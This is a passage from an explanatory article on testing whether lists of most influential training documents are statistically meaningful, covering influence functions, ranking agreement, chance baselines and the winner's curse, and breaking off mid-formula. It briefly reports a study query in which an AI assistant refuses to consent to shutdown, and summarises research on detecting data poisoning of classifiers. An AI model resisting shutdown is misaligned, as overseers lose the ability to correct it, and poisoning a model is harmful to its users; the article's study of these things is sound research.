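# Testing whether a list of most influential training documents is statistically meaningful: chance baselines, training seeds and Hessian approximations

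## What an influence score is and what a top-k list claims

Training data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to its training data. Given one output of a trained language model, such a method assigns every training document an influence score, which estimates how much that document raised or lowered the model's tendency to produce the output. The output under study, usually a prompt together with its completion, is called the query. The k documents with the highest scores form a top-k list. People use these lists to debug models, choose training data and argue about credit and payment for rights holders.

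The central technique, the influence function, comes from robust statistics in the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. One query in that paper was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction passage about a lonely ship's computer, Hal, that wants its crew to stay. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top sequences included a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America and a report on a coalition crisis in Israel, which shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". Whether these results show that the larger model drew on stories about machines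 that want to live depends on how one interprets a list of most influential sequences.

Suppose a language model was trained on a corpus of 1,000,000 documents. Given the prompt "The Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in the year", it correctly answers "1494". An attribution method scores every document for this query and returns the top ten. Three of the ten give the date of the treaty. Four discuss the treaty, or the rivalry between Spain and Portugal in the Atlantic, without giving the date. Two concern other treaties and contain the words "was signed in the year", and one is a ferry timetable. In the whole corpus, 200 documents discuss the treaty, and 40 of these state its date.

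### From leaving a document out to the influence function

The most direct way to measure what a document contributed is to take it away and train again. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a text $z$, a number that falls as the model gives the text more probability. Training on documents $z_1,\dots,z_N$ looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)$$

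Let $\theta^{*}_{-m}$ be the parameters that the same training yields without document $z_m$. The leave-one-out effect of $z_m$ on the query $z_q$ is the resulting change in the query's loss:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z_m,z_q)=L(z_q,\theta^{*}_{-m})-L(z_q,\theta^{*})$$

A positive value means that the model does worse on the query when it is trained without the document, so the document had supported the output. Computing this value for every document in the invented corpus would take a million training runs.

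The influence function replaces those runs with calculus. Instead of deleting the document outright, give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective and follow the optimum as the weight changes:

$$\theta^{*}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)$$

At an optimum the gradient of the objective is zero, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

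$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^{*}(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta^{*}(\epsilon))=0$$

Now differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The sum contributes the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, multiplied by the rate at which the optimum moves. The other term contributes the document's own gradient. Solving for the movement gives

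$$\frac{d\theta^{*}}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^{*})$$

By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate $-\nabla L(z_q,\theta^{*})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^{*})$. Removing the document means taking away its weight of $1/N$, so $\epsilon=-1/N$ and the two minus signs cancel. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every document and has no bearing on the ranking. What remains is the influence score:

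$$I(z_m,z_q)=\nabla L(z_q,\theta^{*})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^{*})$$

The influence score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document gradient. The document gradient gives the direction in which the document pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian amplifies that pull where the training loss is flat and the parameters can move without raising it much, and shrinks the pull where the loss rises steeply. Multiplying by the query gradient then measures how much of the movement matters for the query.

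For example, a one-parameter model fits a single number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as the loss. The best fit is the mean, 4. For a query value of 5, the loss is 0.5. Removing the data point 10 lowers the mean to 2 and raises the query's loss to 4.5, so the leave-one-out effect is +4. With gradients of −1 and −6, a Hessian of 1, $N=4$ and the factor $1/N$ restored, the formula gives +1.5. This estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the formula assumes a small change in weight and removing one point here drops a quarter of the data. With a million data points, the same formula would underestimate the shift in the mean by only one part in a million.

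The derivation requires a unique optimum and an invertible Hessian. Grosse and colleagues explain that large neural networks usually have neither, because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and training stops before it converges. Practitioners therefore take an approximate Hessian, such as EK-FAC, add a positive constant called damping to its diagonal, and invert the result. The resulting score describes a more local change, in a model that stays close to its final weights, rather than the effect of training from scratch.

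The leave-one-out effect is itself an awkward target for two reasons. First, repeated training runs differ even on identical data. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes much of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining to this randomness. Second, a document may have near copies. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one of several copies is likely to change nothing, although the copies together matter. In the invented corpus, 40 documents state the date of the treaty. Each could have a leave-one-out effect close to zero while the 40 together are the whole reason for the answer.

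### Which sign means support

With the score written as above, documents that support the output have positive scores and documents that work against it have negative scores. Garima and colleagues call them proponents and opponents. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, so a positive score there means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence.

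Other published formulas use different sign conventions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang reported the derivative of the query's loss for adding weight to a document, which has a minus sign in front, so a supporting document scores negative. Grosse and colleagues keep the minus sign but measure the log-probability of the completion, so a supporting document scores positive. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) give the formula for a general model output and omit the minus sign. As printed, a positive score means support if the output is a loss and opposition if it is a log-probability.

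Users of attribution code can check its sign convention by scoring the query as though it were a training document. The score should be $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the query's gradient, and this is positive for every positive-definite Hessian $H$. If the code returns a negative number, the ten documents it ranks highest are the ten strongest opponents.

### Other scorers

Several methods keep the idea of comparing gradients and change the rest.

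- Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and compares the query's gradient with the document's gradient at the final weights. It is the cheapest of the group.
- TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, multiplies the two gradients at several checkpoints (saved states of the model from one training run), weights each product by the learning rate and adds them up. The sum estimates how far training on the document lowered the query's loss along the way, which is a different quantity from the effect of removal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that using only selected checkpoints can cost accuracy.
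- TRAK, from Park and colleagues, treats the network as a linear model around its trained weights, compresses the gradients by random projection and applies a leave-one-out formula known from logistic regression.
- TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built for a model of 8 billion parameters, divides each gradient component by its typical size, projects the result down, corrects it with an approximate Hessian fitted partly to the queries, and scales every gradient to length one.

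These shortcuts affect a top-k list to different degrees. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) theoretically analyzes TRAK's three approximations for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The approximate leave-one-out formula adds negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds considerable error, but highly influential points remain distinguishable from uninfluential ones. The random projection can do more harm, because with too few dimensions TRAK may fail to identify the influential points at all. Language models usually have far more parameters than training documents, so the reassuring findings about the first two approximations may not apply to them.

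Scaling gradients to length one also turns the score into a cosine between −1 and 1, so it no longer estimates a change in loss. Chang and colleagues do this deliberately, because some documents have such large gradients that they would otherwise appear in the lists of many unrelated queries. A TrackStar score of 0.3 therefore has no common unit with a score from an unscaled influence function, and only the rankings can be compared between scorers.

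### Four claims, each with its own null hypothesis

Every scorer returns a top-ten list, even for a query on which no document had any particular effect. The list is evidence only in relation to a specific claim, and people make at least four claims about such lists. Each claim has a different null hypothesis, which describes a situation where the claim is false but the list looks the same.

1. The scores at the top are higher than chance gives. Under the null hypothesis, the ten scores come from the same distribution as those of documents with no bearing on the query, and these ten lead only because some documents must.
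2. The documents bear on the property that the query depends on, and not just on its topic. In the invented case the property is the year 1494. Here the null hypothesis is that documents which state the year score no higher, on average, than documents about the treaty which omit it.
3. The same list would return under another Hessian approximation, or from another training run on the same data. If this is false, two such lists share no more documents than unrelated lists would.
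4. Removing the documents would change the output. The null hypothesis is that the model, retrained without the ten, gives "1494" a probability within the range that retraining without ten other documents also produces.

A list can meet one of these and fail the next. Ten documents about the treaty could score far above chance even if none of them gives its date. The 40 documents that do give the date may be interchangeable, in which case each training run could rank a different ten of them highest, and the lists would be relevant but not reproducible. Or the same ten could appear under every approximation and every seed (the number that fixes the random parts of training), and removing them could still have no effect because the other 30 would remain in the corpus.

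Chang and colleagues found a large gap in real data between the passages that state a fact and the passages that most influence a model's answer. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword-search formula that does not use the model. BM25 was better at retrieving passages that state the fact, but one further training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by more. Some of TrackStar's passages stated the fact, while others only made the model more likely to produce common names or the kind of answer a relation takes. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text. This 2024 experiment added documents rather than removing them. Sindlinger and colleagues have since trained small models with and without the documents that carry a chosen property. They too found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often did not contain the property itself.

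A top-k list ranks only the documents that were scored, so $N$ in any calculation about chance should be the number scored. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus and expected to have missed sequences more influential than those they printed. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about five million sentences, and Chang and colleagues scored all 365 million examples in their corpus.

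### How far two lists agree

Deciding whether a list reappears requires a measure of agreement between rankings, and the common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings over all documents. If document $i$ moves by $d_i$ places from one ranking to the other, and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

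It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Jaccard overlap at k looks only at the two top-k lists, $A$ and $B$, and divides the number of documents they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten that share five documents contain 15 distinct documents, so their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, rather than 0.5. The order within the lists doesn't affect the overlap.

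Rank-biased overlap does take account of order. It computes the shared fraction $A_d$ of the two lists at every depth $d$ and averages these fractions with weights that shrink as one goes down:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The constant $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. At $p=0.9$ the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the total weight.

The overlap between two top-k lists has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two lists of $k$ documents are drawn at random from a corpus of $N$, each document in the first list has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the second, so the lists share $k^2/N$ documents on average. For $k=10$ and $N=1{,}000{,}000$ that is 0.0001 documents, so even one shared document would be remarkable against this baseline. But the baseline is easy to beat, because any method that is sensitive to topic will draw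 on the same small part of the corpus. If two methods each pick ten documents at random from the 200 about the treaty, they will share $100/200=0.5$ documents on average, 5,000 times the figure for the whole corpus, though they agree only on the subject.

Correlation over all documents is the least useful of these measures for a top-k list, because Spearman's formula weights every document equally and ten documents are only 0.001% of the corpus. If the top ten of the million documents swap places with those at ranks 100,001 to 100,010 and the rest stay in place, twenty documents move 100,000 places each. The squared moves sum to $2\times10^{11}$ and $\rho$ is 0.9999988, but the Jaccard overlap at ten is zero. Conversely, if the top ten stay in place and the other 999,990 are shuffled, the correlation drops to roughly zero while the overlap stays at 1. Two methods can therefore correlate at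 0.99 without sharing any document in their top ten.

The largest recent comparison of methods shows that how similar two methods appear can depend on the choice of measure. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven base models and five tasks, with 1,000 documents for each combination. They computed Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations (Kendall's is based on pairs) and rank-biased overlap. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. For plain gradient similarity and a Hessian-adjusted influence score, the correlation over all documents was negligible, but the pairwise predictions were good. They conclude that a low rank correlation does not necessarily rule out substituting one method for another.

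That may be too generous for top-k lists. Kendall's correlation already measures agreement on random pairs, so the two results should be consistent. They probably differ because the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranks the documents exactly backwards then gets a perfect score. If two methods rank documents in the same order for some queries and in opposite orders for others, the average correlation will be near zero, but the pairwise predictions will still be good. The reversal makes a top-k list useless, because it puts opponents where the supporters should be.

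### The linear datamodeling score

Agreement between two scorers does not make either of them right, and for that one has to go back to retraining. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, as a way of doing so without leaving out one document at a time. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the corpus, each containing the same fraction of the documents, and train a model on each. Record the output $f$ of every model on the query, for instance the log-probability of "1494". Then predict each output by adding up the influence scores $\tau_i$ of the documents in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the recorded outputs and the predictions:

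$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z_q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z_q;\theta^{*}(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that the summed scores put the retrained models in the right order, and a value of 0 means that they don't help predict the order. Averaging over many queries measures the method as a whole. The scores and $f$ must use the same sign convention, so if positive scores mean support, $f$ must be a log-probability, which rises with support, rather than a loss.

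The sum in the formula assumes that the effect of a group of documents is the total of their separate effects. Near copies violate this assumption. If each of the 40 dated documents has almost no effect on its own, the sum is also close to zero, even though removing all 40 could leave the model unable to give the answer. Random subsets of half the corpus seldom reveal the problem, because they nearly always contain about 20 of the 40.

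LDS also evaluates the scores of the whole corpus, so a method could have a respectable LDS even if its top ten were worthless. Suppose the scores in the invented corpus scatter around zero with a typical size of 1, and each of the ten listed documents scores 30. How much the summed scores vary between subsets depends on the squares of the individual scores. The ten contribute $10\times900=9{,}000$ and the rest about 1,000,000, so the listed documents account for less than 1% of the variation that LDS tests.

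Park and colleagues needed 100 to 500 trained models to compute an LDS, which was feasible for the image classifiers and small BERT language models they used. Chang and colleagues judged such retraining infeasible for full-scale language-model pretraining, so a top-k list from a model of that size will rarely come with its own LDS.

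## Compare the top scores with what chance alone produces

If an attribution method gave random scores to the million documents in the invented corpus, the highest score would still look extreme next to a typical one. The top document is chosen because its score is the largest, so the fair comparison is with the largest of a million chance scores rather than with a single one.

### The largest of a million draws

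Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one chance score is at most $x$. The largest of $N$ independent scores, $M_N$, is at most $x$ only if all of them are:

$$P(M_N\le x)=F(x)^N\approx e^{-N(1-F(x))}$$

Among a million draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest is about 4.9 on average and the tenth largest about 4.3. The probability that at least one of the million draws reaches 4.9 is 38%, even though the probability for a single draw is only about one in two million. Using the single-draw probability as the p-value for a top document with that score would therefore greatly overstate its significance.

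The simplest correction for this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. An error rate of 5% over a million documents leaves $5\times10^{-8}$ for each, which corresponds to a z-score of about 5.3. The correction holds even if the scores depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Dependence only makes the correction stricter than necessary. For example, forty near copies of a document with almost the same score count as forty tests, although they amount to little more than one.

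A list of ten can be statistically significant as a group even when no single document reaches a score of 5.3. If the scores are independent, ten or more of a million chance scores exceed 4.4 only 5% of the time. Near-duplicate documents make this calculation unreliable because chance tends to raise their scores together. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected documents that have no real effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $i$ documents, where $i$ is the largest rank whose p-value is at most $iq/N$ and $q$ is the tolerated rate. To accept ten documents at $q=10\%$, the tenth needs a p-value of at most one in a million, which corresponds to a normal score of at least 4.75.

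All of these scores assume a normal distribution, and they are badly wrong if the tail is heavier. With a power-law tail of index 3, a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x\ge1$. Among $N$ documents, one score on average exceeds $x$ when $Nx^{-3}=1$, so the top level is $N^{1/3}$.

| | Standard normal | Power-law tail of index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level that one score in a million exceeds on average | 4.75 | 100 |
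| Level that ten in a million exceed on average | 4.3 | 46 |
| Bonferroni threshold at 5% | 5.3 | 271 |
| Change in the top level when $N$ grows eightfold | +0.4 | doubles |

This power law has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so an ordinary top score of 100 lies 114 standard deviations above the mean. Converting the scores to z-scores and applying the normal threshold of 5.3 would mark about 4,400 documents as significant even though all the scores come from chance. A wide lead over the runner-up is no more reliable, because with this power law the top score is at least twice the second in one out of eight corpora scored by chance alone.

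### A test for the most influential set in linear regression

The two columns of the table belong to two families of maxima. By a result that goes back to Fisher and Tippett in 1928, the maximum of many independent draws, once shifted and rescaled, can settle into only three kinds of distribution. Tails that fall exponentially or faster, like the normal's, lead to the Gumbel distribution. Power-law tails of index $\xi$ lead to the Fréchet distribution. With location $a$ and scale $b$, these are

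$$P_{\text{Gumbel}}(M\le x)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-a)/b}\big),\qquad P_{\text{Fréchet}}(M\le x)=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\tfrac{x-a}{b}\Big)^{-\xi}\Big)$$

A smaller $\xi$ means a heavier tail. The Weibull distribution covers scores with a fixed upper bound.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) turns this theory into a test for linear regression. A regression predicts outcomes $y$ from features $X$ with coefficients $\hat\theta$ and leaves residuals $r=y-X\hat\theta$. The influence of a set $S$ of observations is the difference between the coefficients fitted with and without it, $\Delta(S)=\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-S}$. The most influential set of size $k$ is the one that shifts the coefficient of interest furthest in the chosen direction.

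Least squares allows an exact formula for this shift. The full fit satisfies $X^{\top}X\hat\theta=X^{\top}y$. Splitting both sides into the set $S$ and the rest, and moving the part of $S$ to the right, gives

$$X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}\,\hat\theta=X_{-S}^{\top}y_{-S}+X_S^{\top}r_S$$

The fit without the set satisfies the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other and inverting yields

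$$\Delta(S)=\big(X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}X_S^{\top}r_S$$

where $\lambda$ is an optional ridge penalty. An influence function would use all observations in the inverted matrix, and so it underestimates the effect of sets and of observations with extreme features. In the earlier example of fitting one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the residual of the last point is 6 and three points remain without it. The exact formula gives a shift of 6/3 = 2, which is correct, where the influence function gives 6/4 = 1.5.

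The limiting distribution of the largest influence depends on how the set size $k$ grows with the sample. If $k$ stays fixed and the feature or the residual has a power-law tail, the limit is Fréchet with the index of the heavier tail. If neither has such a tail, the limit is Gumbel. If $k$ grows without bound but more slowly than the sample, the limit is Gumbel as long as the products of feature and residual satisfy a central limit theorem. The theory assumes that features and residuals are independent and that features have a finite second moment. A supporting lemma also needs a finite fourth moment. The result for growing sets looks less secure, because the proof sketch applies the central limit theorem to the members of $S$ as if they were an ordinary sample, even though they were selected for their large products.

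The test has three steps:

1. Choose the family. Estimate the tail indices of the features and residuals by maximum likelihood, and use the Gumbel distribution if $1/\xi$ is close to zero or the set is of the growing kind, and the Fréchet otherwise.
2. Estimate its parameters from block maxima. Set the suspicious set aside, divide the remaining sample into $M$ blocks, find the most influential set in each, and fit the distribution to these maxima. The full sample is $M$ times as large as a block, so its maximum lies higher. For the Gumbel distribution the correction adds $b\log M$ to the location. For the Fréchet, the algebra multiplies the scale by $M^{1/\xi}$.
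3. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that the fitted distribution yields a maximum at least as large as the observed one.

The fitted distribution describes maxima, so it already accounts for the search through all sets of size $k$. Konrad and Kuschnig advise a further correction when a researcher tries several set sizes or several coefficients, because the distribution doesn't account for those extra comparisons.

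The simulations used features and residuals drawn from normal distributions, from Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom (which has a tail of index 5), or one from each, with 1,000 datasets per sample size. With two normals, the estimate of $1/\xi$ averaged 0.07 at 50 observations and 0.01 at 1,000, against a prediction of 0. With two t-distributions, it averaged 0.23 and 0.21 at the same sample sizes, against a prediction of 0.2. The mixed cases approached the prediction more slowly, averaging 0.16 and 0.17 at 1,000 observations. In both of these cases, the prediction lies above the upper quartile of the estimates at 1,000 observations, although according to a note to the results it always lies between the quartiles. The estimated scale was also slightly too small, which makes p-values too small.

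They then applied the test to disputed and standard datasets:

| Data | Observations removed | Effect on the coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged terrain and income in Africa | Seychelles | influence 0.077 | excessive, p < 0.001 |
| Same | Seychelles and Lesotho | influence 0.046 | p = 0.216 |
| Head and leg size of 1,295 sparrows | 1, then 1 more | 0.011 to 0.219, then 0.288 | excessive, both p < 0.001 |
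| Law School | 77 | −0.041 to 0.112 | within expected variation |
| Law School | 17 | −0.041 to −0.022 | excessive, p = 0.019 |
| Adult Income | 325 | 0.062 to 0.099, or to 0.021 | within expected variation |
| Boston Housing | 6 | −0.108 to −0.035 | excessive, p = 0.001 |

A group of 77 law students can reverse the sign of a coefficient without being unusual, because the 77 most influential of 378 relevant cases will change almost any estimate substantially. The first sparrow, however, probably has two measurements entered in the wrong columns.

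Some of the p-values need care. For terrain and income, three of the five published values follow from the printed Gumbel parameters. For the Seychelles alone, the paper reports a value below $10^{-16}$, while the same calculation gives about one in a million. Both values lead to the same conclusion. In the Boston data, the estimated $1/\xi$ is 0.29, which Konrad and Kuschnig attribute to the heavy tail of the crime variable. A variable with that tail index, about 3.4, has no finite fourth moment, so the example doesn't meet the conditions of their lemma.

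### What fails to carry over to neural networks

The exact formula depends on squared loss and a linear model. No such formula exists for a language model, so a researcher either retrains the model for every set or tests the estimated scores, in which case errors in those scores carry over to the test result.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. In least squares, an observation's gradient is its feature multiplied by its residual (up to sign), and the theory assumes these two factors are unrelated. In a neural network, a text's gradient combines many such products across layers and tokens, and models tend to predict texts with unusual wording poorly. Konrad and Kuschnig also rule out the Weibull limit because regression influence has no upper bound, but this argument doesn't apply to cosine scores such as TrackStar's, which can't exceed 1.

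The most serious problem is that the test assumes all observations come from one population. Suppose we divide the invented corpus into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 documents and keep the top score from each. The 200 documents about the treaty would fall into about 18% of the blocks. If they score higher than other documents, the block maxima are a mixture of treaty documents and the highest-scoring background documents, and a single Gumbel or Fréchet curve fits neither group. Leaving out the ten listed documents, as the test prescribes, removes only a twentieth of the treaty documents.

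The block method still takes almost no extra compute once you have the scores, and it shows roughly how fast the maximum score grows with the number of documents.

### The tails that researchers have measured

Influence scores in language models appear to have heavy tails. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scored about 5 million training sequences and fitted several distributions to the top 500 scores for each query. A power law fitted best for most queries, ahead of exponential, Weibull and Gumbel curves among others, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject it. The alternatives they listed did not include the lognormal distribution, which is hard to tell from a power law over a short range.

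They report exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for the three queries with the heaviest tails, but it is unclear what the exponent describes. In the printed formula, it describes the probability of exceeding a given score, which would give all three distributions a finite variance. The accompanying text calls the variance infinite, which is right only if the exponent belongs to the density, making the tail indices 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57. For the shutdown query, with its exponent of 2.28, scoring ten times as many sequences raises the expected top score 2.7-fold on the first reading and sixfold on the second. On both readings, the tail is heavier than one with the index of 3 used above.

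*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) later scored 5 million documents for different models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found a similar shape. At the top of the rankings, score against rank gave a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) explains that such a line implies a power-law tail: if the score at rank $R$ is proportional to $R^{-\gamma}$, the probability of exceeding $x$ is proportional to $x^{-1/\gamma}$. A steeper line therefore means a heavier tail. For the reasoning query with the steepest line, the top document was unrelated to the prompt, and *Procedural Knowledge* says noise in the larger model may have produced the steepness.

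Grosse and colleagues also measured how concentrated influence is. In a model of 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. They call this a crude measure because it ignores negative scores, which may cancel much of the total. Scores from *STRIDE* (2026) are far more concentrated. In pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the median query had 53 to 56 documents with non-zero scores. Some of this sparsity comes from the method, because *STRIDE* uses Lasso regression, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. On fine-tuning data, the same method gave the median query 16,732 examples with non-zero scores in the Alpaca instruction set and 36,014 in Tulu.

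These distributions describe the observed scores, which mix documents that matter with documents that don't, so none of them is a null distribution. A few strongly relevant documents would produce a heavy tail on their own. The measurements are therefore a reason to reject the threshold of 5.3, which is based on a normal distribution, but they can't be used to determine the correct threshold.

### Robust outlier scores

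Another weakness of using z-scores to find outliers is that the outliers inflate the mean and standard deviation used to judge them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) dealt with this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to make a model misclassify a chosen input.

Hammoudeh and Lowd first showed how a top-k list can miss an obvious cause. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. These models always classified new zeros as airplanes, while models trained without the 150 were close to guessing. None of the four standard attribution methods they tried consistently placed the handwritten zeros among the five most influential images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The models had learned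 the zeros so well that the loss on them was tiny, which made their gradients small and their scores low. When Hammoudeh and Lowd scaled every gradient to length one, the top five were consistently zeros.

With gradients scaled this way, the scores of clean training data were close to normal. To measure how far a score $v_i$ stands out, they used

$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\operatorname{median}(v)}{Q}$$

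Here $Q$ is about 2.22 times the 25th percentile of all pairwise differences between scores. Up to half of the data can be contaminated before the median or $Q$ breaks down, whereas one extreme value can shift a mean or standard deviation arbitrarily far. The size of a query's tail is then its $\kappa$-th largest $\sigma_i$. With $\kappa = 10$, for instance, a single outlying document cannot trigger an alarm, but the method misses attacks with fewer than ten examples. In one test on a text classifier with 125 million parameters, the scaled scores almost perfectly separated 50 poisoned sentences from 67,349 clean ones.

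Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked each input's tail against the tails of other inputs rather than converting these scores to p-values, because the normal level varies with the model, the data and the settings. Language-model scores need the same caution. Dividing by $Q$ makes the scale robust but leaves a power-law tail just as heavy, so a robust score of 50 may still be ordinary.

### How to build an empirical null

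Running the method where the claimed effect is absent is more direct than comparing a query with other queries, because it generates the top scores that chance alone produces. The hard part is choosing what to replace or shuffle. The change has to come before scoring, since shuffling the finished scores among the documents leaves the largest score the same.

For the Tordesillas query, one could build null queries by inventing treaties that appear nowhere in the corpus, putting each name into the same prompt and letting the model supply a year. No document can state these dates. One would then score all million documents for each null query and record the highest score. Because the wording is the same, documents that only share the phrase "was signed in the year" can score highly for the invented treaties too, and the test discounts them. With null queries about cookery or football, those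 documents would wrongly count as evidence. In general, the test discounts whatever the null queries share with the real one. Comparison sets of real documents address the same problem using the corpus instead of invented queries.

Scores for the null queries also have to be on the same scale as scores for the real queries. When the model assigns low probability to an invented date, the query gradient is larger, which enlarges every score. To correct for this, one can divide the scores by the length of the query gradient or, as *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* does, by the completion's negative log-probability.

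Each trial must repeat the entire selection process. If the researcher narrowed the corpus with a keyword search, each null query needs its own. If they tried three damping values and kept the most convincing list, each trial must do the same. Trials must also repeat any filtering. Grosse and colleagues, for example, usually passed over sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. If the trials kept such sequences, the null scores would have a heavier tail than the scores in the list being tested. Skipping a step can bias the result in either direction, but skipping a search for the best setting always favours the list.

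The largest observed score can then be compared with the largest scores that chance produces. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this for features inside a model rather than documents. They looked for features that were more active when a model answered introspective questions in a characteristic vocabulary than when it gave practical instructions. To measure how large a difference chance produces, they shuffled the answers between the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. One model had 32,000 features. They used raw differences because standardizing within each shuffle inflated the statistic.

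With $B$ null trials and maxima $M_1,\dots,M_B$, the p-value of the observed maximum is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:M_b\ge M_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The p-value is valid if the real query is no different in kind from the null queries when the claim is false. With $B$ null trials, its smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so 200 trials cannot give a p-value below about 0.005. Nineteen trials are just enough to reach 0.05, but a single null maximum above the observed score raises the p-value to 0.10. Testing 100 queries at an overall level of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0005 for each query, which takes at least 1,999 trials.

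Comparing maxima takes far fewer trials than testing each document separately. A separate permutation p-value for each document would have to reach $5\times10^{-8}$ after correction, which takes 20 million trials. But even a few hundred trials may be too many for a large model. *Procedural Knowledge* estimates that ranking a full pretraining corpus for one query takes about as much compute as pretraining. By processing queries together, the study could handle about 80 in one pass over its sample. If one of the 80 were the real query and 79 were null queries, the smallest attainable p-value would be 1/80, or 0.0125. Fitting a Gumbel or Fréchet curve to the 79 maxima would give smaller values, but they would depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

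A significant maximum score means only that the null queries seldom produce one as large. The document with that score may still be irrelevant, like the unrelated top document in *Procedural Knowledge*. Significance at rank one also doesn't extend to ranks two to ten, each of which needs a comparison with the same rank in the null trials or a control of the false discovery rate. Testing the size of the score can't establish whether the document states the year 1494 or whether the answer would change without it, which are separate questions.

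### The winner's curse

Even if the listed documents have an effect, their scores exaggerate it. Suppose the 40 documents that date the treaty each have a true influence of 2, and the method measures it with random error of standard deviation 1. The ten highest scores will average about 3.2, and the highest will be about 4.2 on average. If the influence is measured again with independent errors, the same ten documents will average about 2, and a different ten will probably score highest. This happens because the documents with the highest scores are disproportionately those whose errors happened to be positive, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

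If the other 999,960 documents in the corpus have no influence but the same measurement error, the tenth largest of their scores is about 4.3. On average, fewer than one of the 40 dated documents scores above that, so the top-ten list consists almost entirely of documents with no effect, each of which appears more than twice as influential as the documents that matter.

The inflated top scores shouldn't be used to estimate the documents' effects. An unbiased estimate needs a new measurement whose errors are independent of those in the scores that produced the list. Rephrasing the query makes the errors only partly independent, because those from the training run remain, and only repeated training runs can expose them.

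How many measurements it takes to identify the right list depends on the gap at its lower edge. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derived a guarantee for shortlists of attention heads, the components through which a language model relates words to one another. If each candidate's score is an average over $n$ independent measurements, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest error among $N$ candidates is at most

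$$\eta=\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{n}}$$

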